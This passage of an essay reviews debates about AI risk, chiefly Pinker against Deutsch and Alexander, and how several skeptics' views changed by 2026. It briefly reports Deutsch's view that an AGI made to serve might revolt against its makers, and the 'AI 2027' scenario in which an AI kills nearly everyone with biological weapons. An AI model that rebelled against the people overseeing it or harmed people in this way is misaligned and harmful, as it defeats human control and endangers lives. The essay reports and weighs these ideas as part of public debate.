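Pinker granted this in theory but did not think engineers would get to AGI that way, and Deutsch agreed that they lack the knowledge to write the program. Pinker then asked why anyone would want one machine that does everything, when specialized machines are so much more efficient. He said nobody should hope for ChatGPT to drive a car one day. Deutsch answered that his washing machine, which once would have needed specially designed electronics, now contains a general-purpose chip, because programming a cheap universal computer costs less than designing a special circuit. Pinker replied that you still wouldn't want to play video games on it. So far Deutsch's example has fit AI on computers better,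 since companies now sell one model for writing, programming and mathematics, but driverless taxis still use systems built for driving.

They disagreed most about obedience. Deutsch said that an AGI would be a person with rights, that making it work for us would be slavery, and that the most plausible AI disaster is a slave revolt. Pinker asked why an AGI would mind. He said, citing Hume as he had against Russell, that a machine's goals are separate from its intelligence, so engineers could build one that was content to serve forever. Deutsch thought such a machine could not be creative. He argued that nobody in 1900 would have guessed that uranium would be a good source of electricity, so a machine limited to the ideas people then considered relevant would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that the machine should be free to consider any idea, but asked why it should also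 be free to choose its goals. Deutsch answered that it would have to decide whether to work on steam, batteries or sunlight, and would need values it could revise as it learned.

Pinker made the stronger argument in this exchange. A machine can revise its plans without revising the goal they serve, and AI systems have found original proofs for problems that people chose for them. But his argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom's does. Under that thesis, a machine with the goal of serving people is one possibility among many, so someone has to ensure that outcome.

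Pinker concluded that people should build AI "as tools rather than as agents or rivals", and offered this as a reason not to worry. Many people who fear superintelligence would gladly accept that recommendation. But companies have put enormous effort into agents because customers will pay for a system that finishes a job without supervision, so Pinker's recommendation has become a criticism of the industry.

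### The duel Pinker declined

On September 20, 2026, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs and depends on who is in the audience. The three-point swing in Toronto illustrates how little such a vote can settle. Pinker apologized for any offense and praised Alexander's integrity, but stood by his claim that most of the scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine.

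Alexander replied on October 6, mostly to Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. Alexander said his case does not require anything so philosophical, because GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass people. He pointed out that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker had doubted there would be much further improvement, and had been wrong each time.

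Steady improvement doesn't guarantee that models will surpass people at everything, since a series like ½, ¾, ⅞ rises forever without reaching 1. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason for it to stop just below human ability, and in mathematics it did not stop there.

He also tried to defend the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Psychologists have found that rats which do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as people do, and researchers have found similar patterns across species of primates and birds. The AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either. This is weaker evidence for a single underlying ingredient than it looks. Newer cars are both faster and safer than old ones, but their speed and safety come from different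 parts. Still, a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't need a single ingredient.

Pinker's longest answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), appeared on November 23. It opens with "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that its authors considered 2027 the most likely year and that it was only about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because 2027 was their date for extremely capable AI, and the killing in the story happens in 2030. He also notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written as a letter from the novelist, Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". He also argues that AI's dependence on chips and electricity made by people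 is insurance against disaster. Both points go back to his 2018 book.

Robbins noticed that Pinker and Alexander, despite the insults, agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies pay for the harm they cause. His open letter likewise appeared under a line saying that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". In 2018 he had counted on engineers to test their machines and had not asked for new laws about AI. On November 27, on the podcast *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), he discussed whether intelligence brings a desire for power, the question he had raised in his comment on Lanier twelve years before.

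### Why the paths differ

| Author | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Campaigns for regulation, and thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually | Deep learning alone is unreliable, and AI will not exterminate people soon |
| Mitchell | Treats AI as a different kind of intelligence, and is less sure that it needs a body | Language models lack the models of the world that people have |
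| Pinker | Accepts that AI is dangerous enough to regulate | Intelligence is not one quantity, and most stories of extinction are preposterous |
| Lee | Built language models, then gave up training the largest ones | Lost jobs and human misuse matter more than misaligned machines |
| Davis | Reports large gains on his own tests | Machines still reason poorly about physical space |
| Shane | Writes about large language models instead of tiny networks | People trust AI more than they should |

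Marcus's push for regulation after ChatGPT largely continued his earlier position. He and Davis had said in 2019 that AI needed government regulation, and they had complained that companies were selling systems nobody should trust. Once hundreds of millions of people were using such systems, he took the same complaint to the Senate. He did not have to admit that he had been wrong about deep learning to do this, and for the most part he has not.

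Pinker's main objections were philosophical, so no new model could easily refute them. Someone who thinks "exceeds human intelligence" is a confused phrase can accept every new result as the work of one more gadget. Pinker's confidence in 2026 is therefore little evidence of what has happened since 2018. Mitchell made claims she could test, kept testing them, and has changed how she describes machines more than the other authors have.

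Marcus and Pinker now both say that predictions of extinction do harm. Marcus thinks the alarm brings money and power to companies he considers reckless, while Pinker has long feared that it makes the public despair and draws attention away from other problems. They could probably agree on a law that made AI companies liable for damage. They would find it harder to agree on a law that stopped a company from training a more powerful model, because Marcus signed a letter asking for such a pause and Pinker considers most of the reasons for a pause preposterous.
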